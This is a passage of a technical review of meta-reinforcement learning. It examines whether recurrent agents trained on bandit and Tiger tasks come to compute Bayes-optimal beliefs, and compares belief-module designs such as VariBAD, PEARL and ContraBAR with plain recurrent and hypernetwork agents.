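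The networks' hidden activity resembled a simpler strategy of staying after a win and switching after a loss. The signals that predicted the next choice broke down before exploratory choices, when the network expected little reward. A network can therefore reach human-level reward on a bandit task with changing rewards without seeking out uncertain options. Its activations may still encode uncertainty, but if so, the network didn't use it to guide exploration as people did.

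A more direct test is to change the network's activity and see what the agent does. Wang and colleagues (2018) replaced the network's reward input with the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, and then raised or lowered this signal after particular choices. The agent's preferences shifted accordingly, even though its weights were frozen. This shows that the agent's later choices depend on the evidence it stores. But the altered signal changes everything the network computes from it, so the experiment can't show that a belief caused the shift.

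Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025), in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex and recurrent neural networks*, directly edited the hidden activity of recurrent networks. Their task had two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these rates swapped once, at a random point near the middle of a run. The right choice depends on the probability that the swap has happened. In 40 trained networks, the researchers found the direction in activation space that best tracked this probability. Activity along it generally increased after an unrewarded choice and decreased after a rewarded one, as the probability should. The networks' choices changed when the researchers shifted the activity along this direction, using shifts in a random direction as a control.

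This is causal evidence that a recurrent network can act on an internal estimate of something hidden. It doesn't apply directly to RL², because Kim and colleagues did not train their networks on reward. They used a Bayesian model to infer when the swap had happened and trained the networks to switch a few choices later, so the training signal already contained the result of Bayesian inference. None of the studies above edits the hidden state of an agent trained on reward, and such experiments seem rare.

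Even a successful edit in an RL² agent could be ambiguous. An agent that becomes more confident in the left arm also comes to prefer it, so a push along a "belief" direction might simply be changing the preference. A better experiment would change the agent's uncertainty without changing the expected payout. For example, an agent might have two pulls left and a choice between an arm known to pay 52% of the time and an arm whose payout rate could be anything between 0 and 1. If the unknown arm has given one win and one loss, the agent should try it, because that gives 1.06 expected wins over the two pulls, compared with 1.04 for staying with the known arm. If it has given ten wins and ten losses, its expected payout is still 1/2, but trying it gives only 1.02 expected wins, since one more result would hardly change the agent's estimate. An experimenter could shift the hidden state from the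 pattern typical of the first history towards that of the second. If the agent then stopped trying the unknown arm, a change in that arm's expected payout could not be the reason.

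## Do trained agents compute the way a Bayes-optimal agent does?

The probes in the last section each looked for one quantity in an agent's activations. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared whole computations. They checked whether a trained network's memory changes from step to step in the same way as a Bayes-optimal agent's, and whether matching memories lead to matching outputs. This tested the theory of Ortega and colleagues, which predicts that a fully trained network behaves Bayes-optimally and tracks a sufficient statistic of its task. Ortega and Genewein, who helped develop the theory, also worked on the test.

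### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

Mikulik and colleagues needed an optimal agent for comparison, so they chose tasks small enough to solve. In ten tasks, the network only predicts the next observation. Three use coins, three use three-sided dice, two use numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with an unknown mean, and two use numbers from an exponential distribution with an unknown rate. Tasks of the same kind have different priors. For example, one coin's bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, while another coin usually favours tails.

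The other four tasks are two-armed bandits. In one, each arm's probability of reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In another, the first arm gives a reward two thirds of the time on average and the second arm one third. The last two have Gaussian rewards, and the arms' mean rewards vary widely in one task and only slightly in the other. Every trial in the prediction and bandit tasks lasts 20 steps.

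An optimal agent needs to store only two to four numbers for these tasks, such as the win and loss counts for each arm of a bandit. The trained networks each had an LSTM layer between two ordinary layers, with 32 units per layer for prediction and 256 for bandits. An LSTM carries two vectors from one step to the next, so the memory held 64 numbers in the prediction networks and 512 in the bandit agents. In principle, layers of three units would have been enough for the prediction tasks, but Mikulik and colleagues found that the smallest networks trained slowly and erratically.

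The prediction networks learned by minimizing log loss, while the bandit agents learned from reward over 100 million pulls, using IMPALA, a policy-gradient method, with a discount factor of 0.95. For each task, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starting weights.

### Do they behave alike?

For prediction, Mikulik and colleagues measured how far the network's probabilities were from the optimal ones. At each step they computed the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*

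D(p ‖ q) = ∑ₓ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ),

where p is the optimal prediction and q is the network's. They added this up over the 20 steps and averaged it over 500 sequences. The result is also the extra log loss that the network can expect because its predictions are not optimal.

On the coin with a uniform prior, the total was 3.178 before training and 0.006 after. For scale, if the first toss lands heads, the optimal probability of another head is 2/3. A network that predicted 0.6 would add 0.009 to its total on the next toss alone, more than the trained networks accumulated over all 20 tosses. Across the ten prediction tasks, the trained networks' totals ranged from 0.001 to 0.066.

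This measure doesn't suit bandits, because different policies can be equally good. On the first pull of the uniform bandit, for example, always choosing left and choosing at random are both optimal. Mikulik and colleagues therefore used the absolute difference between the network's average reward and the optimal agent's. Their formula adds up rewards over the trial, but the published values are plausible only as averages per pull.

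| Bandit | Difference before training | Difference after training |
|---|---|---|
| Payout rates uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.109 | 0.005 |
| First arm usually better | 0.151 | 0.004 |
| Gaussian rewards, payouts far apart | 0.415 | 0.010 |
| Gaussian rewards, payouts close together | 0.083 | 0.002 |

These are medians over the ten networks, like all the values below. Training removed at least 95% of the difference on every bandit.

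Mikulik and colleagues also measured how far each of the ten networks was from the others and from the optimal agent during training. The networks differed at first, then converged on the optimal agent. Within a trial, they got some steps right before others. The researchers concluded that the Bayes-optimal policy is a fixed point of training, meaning that further training would leave it unchanged. For the bandits, however, the distances were differences in regret, so networks that converged lost similar amounts of reward but could still choose different arms after the same history.

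The tasks require memory. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a feedforward network that saw only the last few steps, performance fell sharply. Lengthening the window to cover the whole trial restored almost all of the lost performance on some tasks, but performance levelled off on others.

### Comparing two state machines

The trained network and the optimal agent are both state machines of the kind Ortega and colleagues described. Each has a rule g that updates its state s after each input x, and a rule f that produces its output.

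Computer scientists have a standard way to compare such machines. Machine M *simulates* machine N if there is a map φ from N's states to M's states that satisfies two conditions for every state and input that can occur:

φ( g_N(x, s) ) = g_M(x, φ(s)), so the updates agree;

f_N(x, s) = f_M(x, φ(s)), so the outputs agree.

If each machine simulates the other, Mikulik and colleagues call them computationally equivalent.

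A neural network's states are lists of real numbers, so an exact match is too much to ask for. The researchers used an approximate version:

1. Record the inputs from a set of trials, feed the same inputs to both agents, and save both agents' states at every step.
2. Reduce the network's state to its first n *principal components*, the directions in which it varies most, where n is the number of values in the optimal agent's state. Rescale the components of both agents' states to have equal variance.
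3. Using 500 trials, train a small neural network φ to predict one agent's state from the other's.
4. On 500 new trials, measure the mean squared error of these predictions. This is the *state error*.
5. Place each predicted state in the agent it was predicted for, read that agent's output, and compare it with the output of the agent that φ started from. The difference is the *output error*.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with φ running the other way.

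In step 2, the first few components captured 88% to 97% of the variance in the trained networks' states. They captured 93% to 98% in untrained networks, so the high figures are not a sign of learning.

### Why the direction matters

With a uniform prior on the coin's bias, the optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails as after tails-heads, because both sequences contain one head and one tail. In either case, it predicts heads on the next toss with probability 1/2.

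Suppose a network stores the count of heads, the count of tails, and a number e that is 1 if the first toss was heads and −1 if it was tails. The map φ from this network's states to the optimal agent's only has to drop e, and the state error is zero.

In the other direction, φ has to predict e from the counts. After one head and one tail, e is 1 if the head came first and −1 if the tail came first, but the counts don't include the order. A map trained on squared error will predict the average, 0, for a squared error of 1 in either case. A third of all two-toss sequences have one head and one tail, so the mean squared error on e is 1/3.

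The output can be wrong too. Suppose that when the counts are equal, the network predicts heads with probability 0.2 + 0.3e². This gives the correct value of 1/2 on real sequences, where e is always 1 or −1, but training has never corrected the prediction at e = 0. If an experimenter places the network in the averaged state, where e = 0, it predicts 0.2, a divergence of 0.22 from the optimal prediction. So a network can predict perfectly on every real sequence and still fail the test in this direction.

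### The results in both directions

Mikulik and colleagues found that the optimal agent simulated the trained networks well, but the networks did not always simulate the optimal agent. The table gives output errors for eight of the fourteen tasks, measured as divergences for the prediction tasks and differences in reward for the bandits. All appear to be averages per step, judging by their size.

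| Task | Network's state mapped to optimal agent, trained | Optimal agent's state mapped to network, trained | Optimal agent's state mapped to network, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, uniform prior | 0.0006 | 0.030 | 0.152 |
| Coin, usually favours tails | 0.0002 | 0.156 | 0.289 |
| Three-sided die, uniform prior | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.176 |
| Gaussian numbers, mean centred on 0 | 0.010 | 0.111 | 0.461 |
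| Bandit, uniform rates | 0.002 | 0.104 | 0.045 |
| Bandit, first arm usually better | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Bandit, Gaussian, payouts far apart | 0.011 | 0.430 | 0.438 |
| Bandit, Gaussian, payouts close together | 0.003 | 0.068 | 0.060 |

The small errors in the first column may not result from training, because a map from the network's state to the optimal agent's counts is a nonlinear probe, which can also succeed on an untrained network, as the last section showed. On the uniform bandit, the state error was already only 0.036 before training and fell to 0.023 after, on a scale where always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. On the bandit whose first arm was usually better, training raised the error from 0.028 to 0.040. Mikulik and colleagues suspected the same reservoir effect.

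The output error adds little information in this direction. Once a probe can recover the counts, the optimal agent will play well from them, so its outputs will be close to the trained network's if that network also plays well, regardless of how the network uses its memory.

The evidence from the prediction tasks is stronger, because training reduced the state error in all ten. The error fell from 0.343 to 0.031 for the uniform coin and from 0.091 to 0.014 for the uniform three-sided die. Training therefore made the optimal agent's state easier to recover from the components in which the network's memory varied most.

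### What goes wrong in the other direction?

Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks' summaries of the past are sufficient but not minimal, perhaps because they keep some record of the order of events. The training objective does not penalize this, as Ortega and colleagues had pointed out.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), one reviewer suggested that the networks might instead have picked up accidental correlations in their training data. If so, they could behave differently from the optimal agent on unfamiliar tasks.

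The procedure could also be responsible. The map φ predicts only the first n components of the network's state, or 4 of 512 for a bandit. Mikulik and colleagues set each of the other 508 to its average value before placing the state in the network. In the trained bandit agents, those components accounted for between 3% and 10% of the variance. If the choice of arm depends on them, the network will play badly even with a perfect φ.

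The published errors are consistent with this explanation. On the uniform bandit, φ had a state error of only 0.021 on the trained network's four leading components, the part of the state it was trained to predict. But the choices read from the resulting states earned 0.104 less per pull than the optimal agent's, nearly as large a shortfall as an untrained network's (0.109).

So if extra distinctions are the cause, they are probably largely in the components that the procedure averages away. A simple control would be to keep the network's own four leading components and average only the rest. If that also ruined the network's choices, the averaging would be the cause, and the original result would be weak evidence on whether the optimal agent's counts can replace the network's memory.

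The untrained networks' results on the bandits are also puzzling. An untrained network plays roughly at chance whatever its state, so its output error on the uniform bandit should be about 0.11, but the published value is 0.045. It is therefore safer not to draw strong conclusions from whether the bandit errors in this direction rose or fell with training.

### A partial test of cause and effect

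When φ maps the optimal agent's states to network states, the experimenter can place a state in the network and read its output. Most probe studies lack this kind of intervention. With the opposite mapping, the experimenter changes only the state of the optimal agent, whose workings are already known.

The causal evidence about the networks therefore comes from the direction with the worse results. This evidence is fairly good for the uniform three-sided die. States built from the optimal agent's counts gave predictions with an error of 0.010 per step, compared with 0.176 for an untrained network, so the trained network's predictions depend on parts of its memory that track the counts. The effect is weaker for the coin that usually favours tails, where the error was more than half the untrained network's. For most of the bandits, the only tasks where the agent acts, the intervention gives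 little support to the idea that the agent's choices depend on these parts of its memory in the right way.

Mikulik and colleagues also read only one output from each implanted state and didn't run the network further, so they could not observe whether later results would update the implanted counts correctly. Because each implanted state replaces everything in the memory at once, the test can't separate the effect of uncertainty about an arm from the effect of its expected payout. The experiment proposed at the end of the last section would separate them.

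### The choice of reference

The "optimal" bandit agent in these experiments follows the Gittins strategy, which is not exactly optimal when a trial has a fixed end. Mikulik and colleagues wrote out the exact calculation for 20 pulls, then used precomputed Gittins indices because a naive calculation would be intractable. For the two bandits that pay 0 or 1, backward induction would have given the exact answer.

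The error is probably small with only two arms, but the differences it could affect are also small. A network trained on 20-pull trials can learn to stop exploring near the end, so it might earn slightly more than the Gittins strategy. Mikulik and colleagues report absolute differences, which don't show whether a network earned 0.005 more or less per pull than the reference.

Another NeurIPS reviewer asked about the histories used for the comparison. In the bandit tasks, the trained network always chose the arms, and the optimal agent received the same actions and rewards. Both agents therefore had the same evidence, but the researchers fitted and tested φ only on histories that the network tends to produce. For instance, if the network rarely returns to an arm after two losses, the test provides little evidence about what its memory would hold if it did. The prediction tasks avoid this problem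 because the observations don't depend on the network's predictions.

Kuo and colleagues later reused the method with histories from the Bayes-optimal agent instead, and the asymmetry remained. For the recurrent layer of RL² on their two-armed bandit, the state error was about 0.012 when they mapped the network to the optimal agent and 0.114 when they mapped the optimal agent to the network. Their description of the method doesn't mention reducing the network's state to a few components. If they skipped that step, it may explain why they could detect a difference in the states that Mikulik and colleagues saw mainly in the outputs.

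A third NeurIPS reviewer was unsure how much of the structural result was due to φ, which has three hidden layers and can learn complicated relationships. The reviewer proposed repeating the analysis on an agent that could see only its last few observations. Such an agent should fail the simulation test if the test works. The published paper shows that agents of this kind perform worse, but it doesn't apply the simulation test to them. Comparing trained with untrained networks helps, but an untrained recurrent network may still preserve the whole history, which an agent with a short window can't do.

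### What does "implement" mean?

A device implements a computation if we can map its physical states to the states of the computation, and several physical states may map to the same one. A pocket calculator implements addition even though many different patterns of charge in its circuits can stand for the number 7. By this standard, a network that also remembers the order of the tosses can still implement the optimal agent. Mikulik and colleagues found a close match when mapping the network's states to the optimal agent's, which is the direction this standard requires.

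Equivalence is a stronger claim because, by the paper's definition, each machine has to simulate the other. The paper's conclusion describes fully trained networks and Bayes-optimal agents as "computationally equivalent". The results don't fully support this, and the discussion section makes the weaker claim that the equivalence holds "to a large extent".

A map alone is not enough to support even the weaker claim, because a flexible enough map can be found for many untrained networks. The evidence for the title's claim is the combination of near-optimal behaviour, which untrained networks lack, and a memory that the map can translate. In the prediction tasks, the map also improves with training, and interventions provide some evidence.

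The title also doesn't imply that the network applies Bayes' rule explicitly. In the 0-or-1 bandits, the optimal agent updates its belief by adding one to a count and chooses an arm by comparing precomputed indices. A network could match it by counting and applying a learned rule to the counts, so the comparison can't show whether the network ever computes a probability. The comparison also doesn't test for planning, because the optimal agent does none during the trial.

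One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that in larger problems, the best action isn't always a simple function of the sufficient statistic. In chess and Go, the board position contains everything a player needs, yet programs search ahead to find a good move, which the recurrent networks in this study cannot do. The same reviewer thought that success on a two-armed bandit, after so much training, was no evidence that the method would work on problems nobody can solve exactly. NeurIPS's meta-review (2020), which summed up the case for acceptance, also expressed doubt, because tasks with exact solutions seem fundamentally different from problems of real significance. The submitted abstract said the results suggest that meta-learning "is a general technique" for approximating Bayes-optimal agents, which the published version changed to "might serve as" one.

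## Does it help to train the belief explicitly?

RL² trains its memory and policy together, using only reward. The memory often stores more than the agent needs, and in some problems the agent fails to use what is stored. A designer can instead split the agent into a *belief module*, trained to summarise what the history implies about the task, and a policy, trained to earn reward by acting on that summary. The main designs differ in what the module learns to predict and how the policy uses the module's output.

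### Training on the true task

During training, the task description is available to the program that draws the task but hidden from the agent. Humplik and colleagues use this description as a label. Their belief module reads the history τ and outputs a distribution b(w | τ) over task descriptions, such as payout rates or the position of a goal. Its loss is −log b(w | τ), where w is the true description. After training, the agent needs no labels.

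Since each label names a single task, this might seem to teach the module to be overconfident. Take the arm that pays with probability 0.25 or 0.75. Three quarters of the training trials that begin with a win have a good arm. If the module assigns probability q to a good arm after a win, its average loss on those trials is

−0.75 log q − 0.25 log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 0.75, the correct posterior. This is the argument that Ortega and colleagues made for predicting results, applied to the task itself. Each label w is an exact sample from the posterior for its trial's history, so nobody has to compute the posterior to train on it. Because the posterior doesn't depend on how the agent chose its actions, the module can also learn from stored trials played by earlier versions of the policy.

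The module's output format limits how good the match can be. When a task description has several parts, Humplik and colleagues give each part its own distribution, and they expect this to overstate uncertainty. Suppose one of two arms is good and the other bad. Before the first pull there are two possible tasks, but a module that treats the arms separately gives probability 1/4 to each of four combinations, two of which are impossible. The policy therefore receives the module's last hidden layer, which contains more information than the output. The policy's gradients do not change the module.

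The experiments included a 20-armed bandit and several simulated robots that had to find a hidden target or run at a hidden speed. In the four robot environments used to test whether labels help, the agent with a belief module outperformed every agent trained without labels. It also generally did better than an agent whose policy network learned to predict the task and earn reward at the same time.

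In the hardest environment, a rolling robot had to visit the tiles of a 3 × 3 grid in a hidden order. The task description was the most useful label there, but the module also helped when it learned to predict the task's number or the action of an expert trained on that task. In the bandit, predicting the best arm helped less than predicting all the payout rates. A belief about which arm is best leaves out those rates, which affect whether exploring further is worthwhile.

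### Learning a belief from predictions

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, dispense with task labels. A recurrent *encoder* reads the history up to step t and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution q(m | τ_{:t}). Here m is a *latent variable*, a short vector that stands for the task but whose components have no meaning fixed in advance. A *decoder* takes a sample of m and predicts the states and rewards of the whole trial, including the steps still to come. The two networks learn by maximising

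ELBO_t = E_{m∼q} [ log p(τ_{:H} | m) ] − D( q(m | τ_{:t}) ‖ q(m | τ_{:t−1}) ),

where H is the last step of the trial and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. ELBO stands for *evidence lower bound*, because the quantity is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives to the data.

The first term measures how well the decoder predicts the trial, given the actions. It breaks down into

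log p(s₀ | m) + ∑ᵢ [ log p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, m) + log p(rᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, m) ],

with one part for the starting state, one for each later state and one for each reward. To score well, m has to carry the information that distinguishes this task from others. The second term penalises the encoder for moving its belief away from the previous step's, so a change has to pay for itself in better predictions. The belief before the first step is a standard Gaussian.

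The full objective adds the return J of the policy:

E [ J + λ ∑ₜ ELBO_t ],

where the expectation is over tasks and λ sets the weight on prediction. The policy is a feedforward network that receives the current state together with the mean and variance of q. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues found it unnecessary to train the encoder on reward, so they optimised the policy separately. They discard the decoder after training. Without the decoder and the ELBO, the design reduces to RL².

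The variance of q is not necessarily a calibrated measure of uncertainty, so an observer can't read a posterior probability directly from it. Suppose m could take only two values, "good arm" and "bad arm", and the decoder had the correct payout rates. In a trial of one pull, the best q after a win would give odds of 3 to 1 for the good arm, as Bayes' rule requires. But Zintgraf and colleagues multiplied the second term by 0.1 in their locomotion experiments, and with that weight the best odds would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. A real decoder learns alongside the encoder and can compensate, so the policy may still get the information it needs even if the variance is miscalibrated.

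The decoder makes the belief easier to see. In a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal, the predicted chance of reward fell to zero in each cell the agent had searched and stayed above zero in the rest. The agent had four episodes of 15 steps, so the best strategy was to search without repeating cells and then return to the goal in every later episode. VariBAD learned this strategy in 4 of 20 training runs and RL² in none, but the other runs of both methods came very close, so training the belief improved the return only slightly. The difference was larger when the trial ran past the four episodes used in training, because RL²'s performance dropped and VariBAD's did not.

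On simulated locomotion tasks, both methods adapted within the first episode, but RL² learned more slowly and less reliably. It got clearly less reward when a cheetah had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards.

### Acting on a sample

*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEARL, which also infers a distribution over a latent task variable z. PEARL draws one z from this distribution and conditions its policy on that sample, rather than on the distribution itself, for a whole episode. It then updates the distribution and draws again, which makes it a learned version of Thompson sampling.

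PEARL's encoder ignores the order of events. Each transition n contributes a Gaussian factor with mean μₙ and variance σₙ², and the product of these factors is the new distribution, with

1/σ² = ∑ₙ 1/σₙ² and μ = σ² ∑ₙ μₙ/σₙ².

When the agent can see the full state, the order of transitions doesn't affect the posterior, just as the order of wins and losses doesn't matter for a bandit arm. But this product narrows with every transition, even when surprising evidence would make the true posterior less certain. For the good-or-bad arm, a loss after two wins lowers the probability that it is good from 0.9 to 0.75.

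PEARL trains its encoder using gradients from a network that estimates the value of actions, plus a penalty when the encoder's output distribution departs from a standard Gaussian. PEARL can reuse old experience to train its policy, and Rakelly and colleagues report that it needed 20 to 100 times less training data than earlier methods.

Sampling makes PEARL explore inefficiently once training is over. Humplik and colleagues compared it with their own belief agent on a task from the PEARL paper, in which a point has to find a target on a semicircle. PEARL checked one possible position per episode. The belief agent swept as much of the semicircle as it could and never searched the same part twice, so it found the target much sooner. If there were ten equally likely positions, for example, an agent that checked one per episode would need 5.5 episodes on average, even without repeats, while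 an agent that could sweep five per episode would need at most two.

Zintgraf and colleagues saw the same weakness in the cheetah task, where PEARL sometimes ran the wrong way for its first two episodes. As in the eleven-armed problem, a policy that acts on a single sample from its belief can explore poorly even when the belief is good.

### Telling futures apart

Predicting every future observation is expensive when the observations are images. Choshen and Tamar avoid it with *contrastive* learning. Their ContraBAR encoder compresses the history into a vector c, and a second network f scores how well a possible future observation fits c. One candidate, o⁺, comes from the same trial, and the others, o⁻, come from different trials. The loss is

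−log [ exp f(c, o⁺) / ( exp f(c, o⁺) + ∑ᵢ exp f(c, oᵢ⁻) ) ],

which is small when the true future gets the highest score.

They prove that if the training data cover every possible history and the networks minimise this loss, c is an information state, so a policy needs nothing else from the history to act optimally. Real data don't cover every history, so they also bound how much an imperfect summary can reduce performance. The bound grows with the cube root of the missing information, so recovering 99.9% of that information shrinks the bound only tenfold.

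The choice of false candidates matters too. Suppose the tasks differ only in where the reward is. If a false candidate shows the agent in a different place from the true one, f can reject that candidate by computing where the agent's actions should have led. Training then doesn't push the encoder to store anything about the reward. Choshen and Tamar dealt with this by hiding the agent's future actions from f.

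On six locomotion tasks, ContraBAR performed about as well as VariBAD and a carefully tuned recurrent agent. VariBAD needed too much memory to run on the image-based tasks, so the baseline there was RL². RL² was slightly better at moving a simple two-jointed arm to a hidden target, but ContraBAR was far better on two tasks with a more realistic robot arm.

Sparse rewards cause a different problem. If an agent almost never gets a reward, a decoder that always predicts "no reward" is nearly always right, so its errors teach the encoder little about the task. Zhang and Qian (2025), in *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, address this by training the encoder on how tasks resemble one another. They define the distance between tasks i and j as

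d(zᵢ, zⱼ) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| + W₂(Tᵢ, Tⱼ) + ‖Iᵢ − Iⱼ‖₁.

R is the predicted reward, T is the predicted distribution of the next state, and I is the action inferred from two successive states. W₂ measures the distance between two distributions. Tasks that behave alike get similar latent vectors, so success on one task can guide behaviour on similar ones. The policy acts on a mixture of this shared belief and a VariBAD-style belief about the current task.

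SimBelief adapted better than VariBAD, PEARL and RL² on six sparse-reward tasks, including reaching, pushing and picking up objects with a robot arm. Each result comes from three training runs. These comparisons measure return, so they don't show whether the mixture is closer to the true posterior.

### The same agent with and without prediction

Most of these studies compare agents that differ in many ways, but Kuo and colleagues compared two with similar architectures. Both agents have a recurrent layer of 256 units, followed by a narrow *bottleneck* of 4 to 16 units and a small network that chooses actions. In RL², reward trains all of these layers. In the other agent, reward trains only the network that chooses actions. The recurrent layer and bottleneck are trained only to predict the next observation and reward, with a VariBAD-style penalty on changes in belief, and the bottleneck holds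 the mean and variance of a latent variable.

They tested both agents on six kinds of problem, all small enough to solve:

- **Two-armed bandit.** Each arm has a fixed payout rate between 0 and 1, and a trial lasts 40 pulls.
- **Dynamic bandit.** Each arm switches at random between two payout rates, such as 0.1 and 0.9, over 300 pulls. There are three versions with different rates or switching speeds.
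- **Stationary Tiger.** One of two doors hides a tiger, which costs the agent 100, and the other hides a treasure worth 10. For a cost of 1, the agent can listen for a hint about the tiger's position, which is right 80% or 70% of the time.
- **Dynamic Tiger.** The tiger also changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step.
- **Oracle bandit.** This is the eleven-armed problem in which one arm's reward reveals the target, with six pulls per trial and the reward given as an ordinary number.
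- **Latent goal cart.** A cart moves along a track towards a hidden goal at one end or the other. Its reward is a noisy measure of its distance from the goal.

The Tiger problems require the agent to track how certain it is. If p is the probability that a door hides the treasure, the average reward for opening it is 10p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 10/11, or about 0.91. When hints are 80% accurate, one hint gives p = 0.8 and a second that agrees gives 0.94. At 70% accuracy, the agent needs three hints that agree. If the tiger can move, old hints become less reliable, so a belief of 0.94 falls to about 0.85 after one step without a new hint.

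Both agents came close to the optimal return on most of these problems. Only the predictive agent did so on the dynamic Tiger problem with 70% accuracy and on the oracle bandit, where RL² inconsistently used the information from the informative arm.

One likely reason for the gap on the oracle bandit is that the predictive agent learns more from each pull. Suppose the oracle's reward is 0.3 and the agent then pulls the seventh arm and gets 1. The predictive agent learns that pulling the seventh arm after a 0.3 gives 1, which improves its encoder even though the choice was poor. RL² learns only that the choice was worse than expected, so it has to find the right response to each of the ten possible oracle rewards by trial and error.

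### A better belief or a tidier one?

Kuo and colleagues used state-machine simulation to compare each agent's bottleneck with the exact belief. The table shows the state errors for some of their tasks. A low error under "belief from agent" means the bottleneck contains the optimal agent's belief, and a low error under "agent from belief" means it contains little else.

| Task | Belief from agent, RL² | Belief from agent, predictive | Agent from belief, RL² | Agent from belief, predictive |
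|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 0.054 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.008 |
| Dynamic bandit, similar arms | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Stationary Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.080 | 0.029 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 80% accuracy | <0.001 | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.018 |
| Oracle bandit | 0.065 | 0.001 | 0.513 | 0.023 |
| Latent goal cart | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.305 | 0.132 |

On the two-armed bandit, the oracle bandit and the cart, the predictive agent has lower errors both in recovering the belief from its memory and in recovering its memory from the belief. On the dynamic bandit and the Tiger problems, the belief is at least as easy to recover from RL²'s memory, and the predictive agent does better only at recovering the memory from the belief. Its advantage on those tasks is a more compact memory, since RL²'s memory already contains the information in the belief.

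Even the advantage in compactness is hard to measure with prediction error, which depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation in a bottleneck doubled and the next layer's weights halved, the agent would behave exactly as before, but the squared error in predicting its bottleneck would be four times larger. Mikulik and colleagues rescaled the states to equal variance before comparing them, but Kuo and colleagues don't describe a similar step, so some of the difference between the agents could come from scale. The share of variance explained would be a safer measure.

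Two *ablations*, experiments that remove or change one part of the design, tested which parts matter. Without the penalty on changes in belief, the match with the exact belief worsened on most tasks. On the oracle bandit, the error in recovering the belief rose from about 0.001 to 0.244. Letting reward also train the encoder improved the match slightly on the two-armed bandit but not overall. Reward gradients therefore seem unnecessary for learning the belief in these problems, as long as the encoder has something useful to predict.

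Kuo and colleagues also tested whether a better representation transfers to related tasks. They trained both agents on the dynamic Tiger with 70% accurate hints and tested them with 80% accurate hints, without further training. The predictive agent's return was −15.94 and RL²'s was −25.56. In a second test, the target in the oracle bandit was always one of the first five arms, and then the task changed so that it was always one of the next five. The predictive agent learned the new version faster.

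The Tiger result is weaker evidence for a transferable belief than it looks. Kuo and colleagues discount rewards by 0.95 per step and use trials of 30 to 40 steps. An agent that only listened would have a return of −15.7 over 30 steps or −17.4 over 40, about the same as the predictive agent's score. RL² did worse than this, so it probably opened doors when it should have kept listening. But we can't tell from the predictive agent's score alone whether it adjusted its belief to the more accurate hints. The fraction of steps on which it opened a door, and how often it chose the right door, would be more informative.

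The study's main limitation is that it can only use problems small enough to solve, because it compares agents with the exact belief. The encoder also predicts only one step ahead. Kuo and colleagues suggest predicting over several time scales, which may matter when an action's consequences appear much later.

### The case for plain recurrence

Training a separate belief can look more useful than it is if the recurrent agent it is compared with is poorly implemented. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, found that almost all earlier papers had implemented this baseline differently, and that most had made choices that hurt its performance. Their version learned faster and reached higher returns than specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments, which covered meta-reinforcement learning and several kinds of partially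 observable problem.

Some important design choices are easy to overlook. Adding inputs such as the previous reward raised returns by up to 30%. The length of history used in training and the underlying learning algorithm also mattered. Separate recurrent networks for the policy and the value estimate worked better than a shared one, because sharing made the gradients larger and hindered learning.

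The last finding bears on Kuo and colleagues' comparison because their RL² agent shares one recurrent network between the policy and the value estimate. In their predictive agent, neither the policy nor the value estimate trains the encoder, so the conflict can't arise. But Ni and colleagues studied a different class of learning algorithm, so the problem may not carry over to RL². The agents that Wang and colleagues trained in 2016 solved a problem similar to the oracle bandit when the informative reward came in one-hot form. This suggests that the difficulty depends partly on the input format, so RL²'s failure on the oracle bandit doesn't establish that reward alone is too weak a signal.

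In *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023) considered the earlier evidence for plain recurrence in meta-reinforcement learning inconclusive. Ni and colleagues had compared their recurrent agent with only one method designed for meta-reinforcement learning, VariBAD, and had tuned their own agent more heavily. Even so, the recurrent agent won on only one of four locomotion tasks and clearly lost on two.

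Beck and colleagues gave every method the same tuning budget and changed how the memory affects the policy. In an ordinary RL² agent, the policy network has fixed weights and receives the recurrent network's hidden state as an input. In their version, the recurrent network feeds a *hypernetwork*, which outputs the policy network's weights, so a change in the history can give the agent a different rule for responding to the current state. The whole agent still learns from reward, and no part of it has to predict the task.

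The recurrent hypernetwork learned fastest and reached the highest return on all three grid worlds, including one designed to favour explicit task inference. That grid world shows the goal only at the first step of each episode. An agent trained to identify the task gets a direct signal to remember the goal, while one trained on reward has to discover that remembering it increases reward.

It did clearly better than the task-inference methods on two locomotion tasks and about as well on the other two. It also beat a version of VariBAD with its own hypernetwork on a Minecraft task that required remembering a signal through 16 rooms. Most results are averages over only three training runs.

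The ordinary recurrent agent performed poorly in the same experiments. Giving its policy network the current state as a separate input closed part of the performance gap, and the hypernetwork closed more of it. Much of the apparent benefit of inferring the task may therefore have come from the recurrent agent's poor connection between memory and action.

Beck and colleagues also trained the recurrent network on reward and task inference together in a grid world. Every version earned less reward than the agent trained on reward alone. Along with the results of Humplik and colleagues, this suggests that a designer who wants an explicit belief should train it separately from the policy.

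### When is a separate belief worth its cost?

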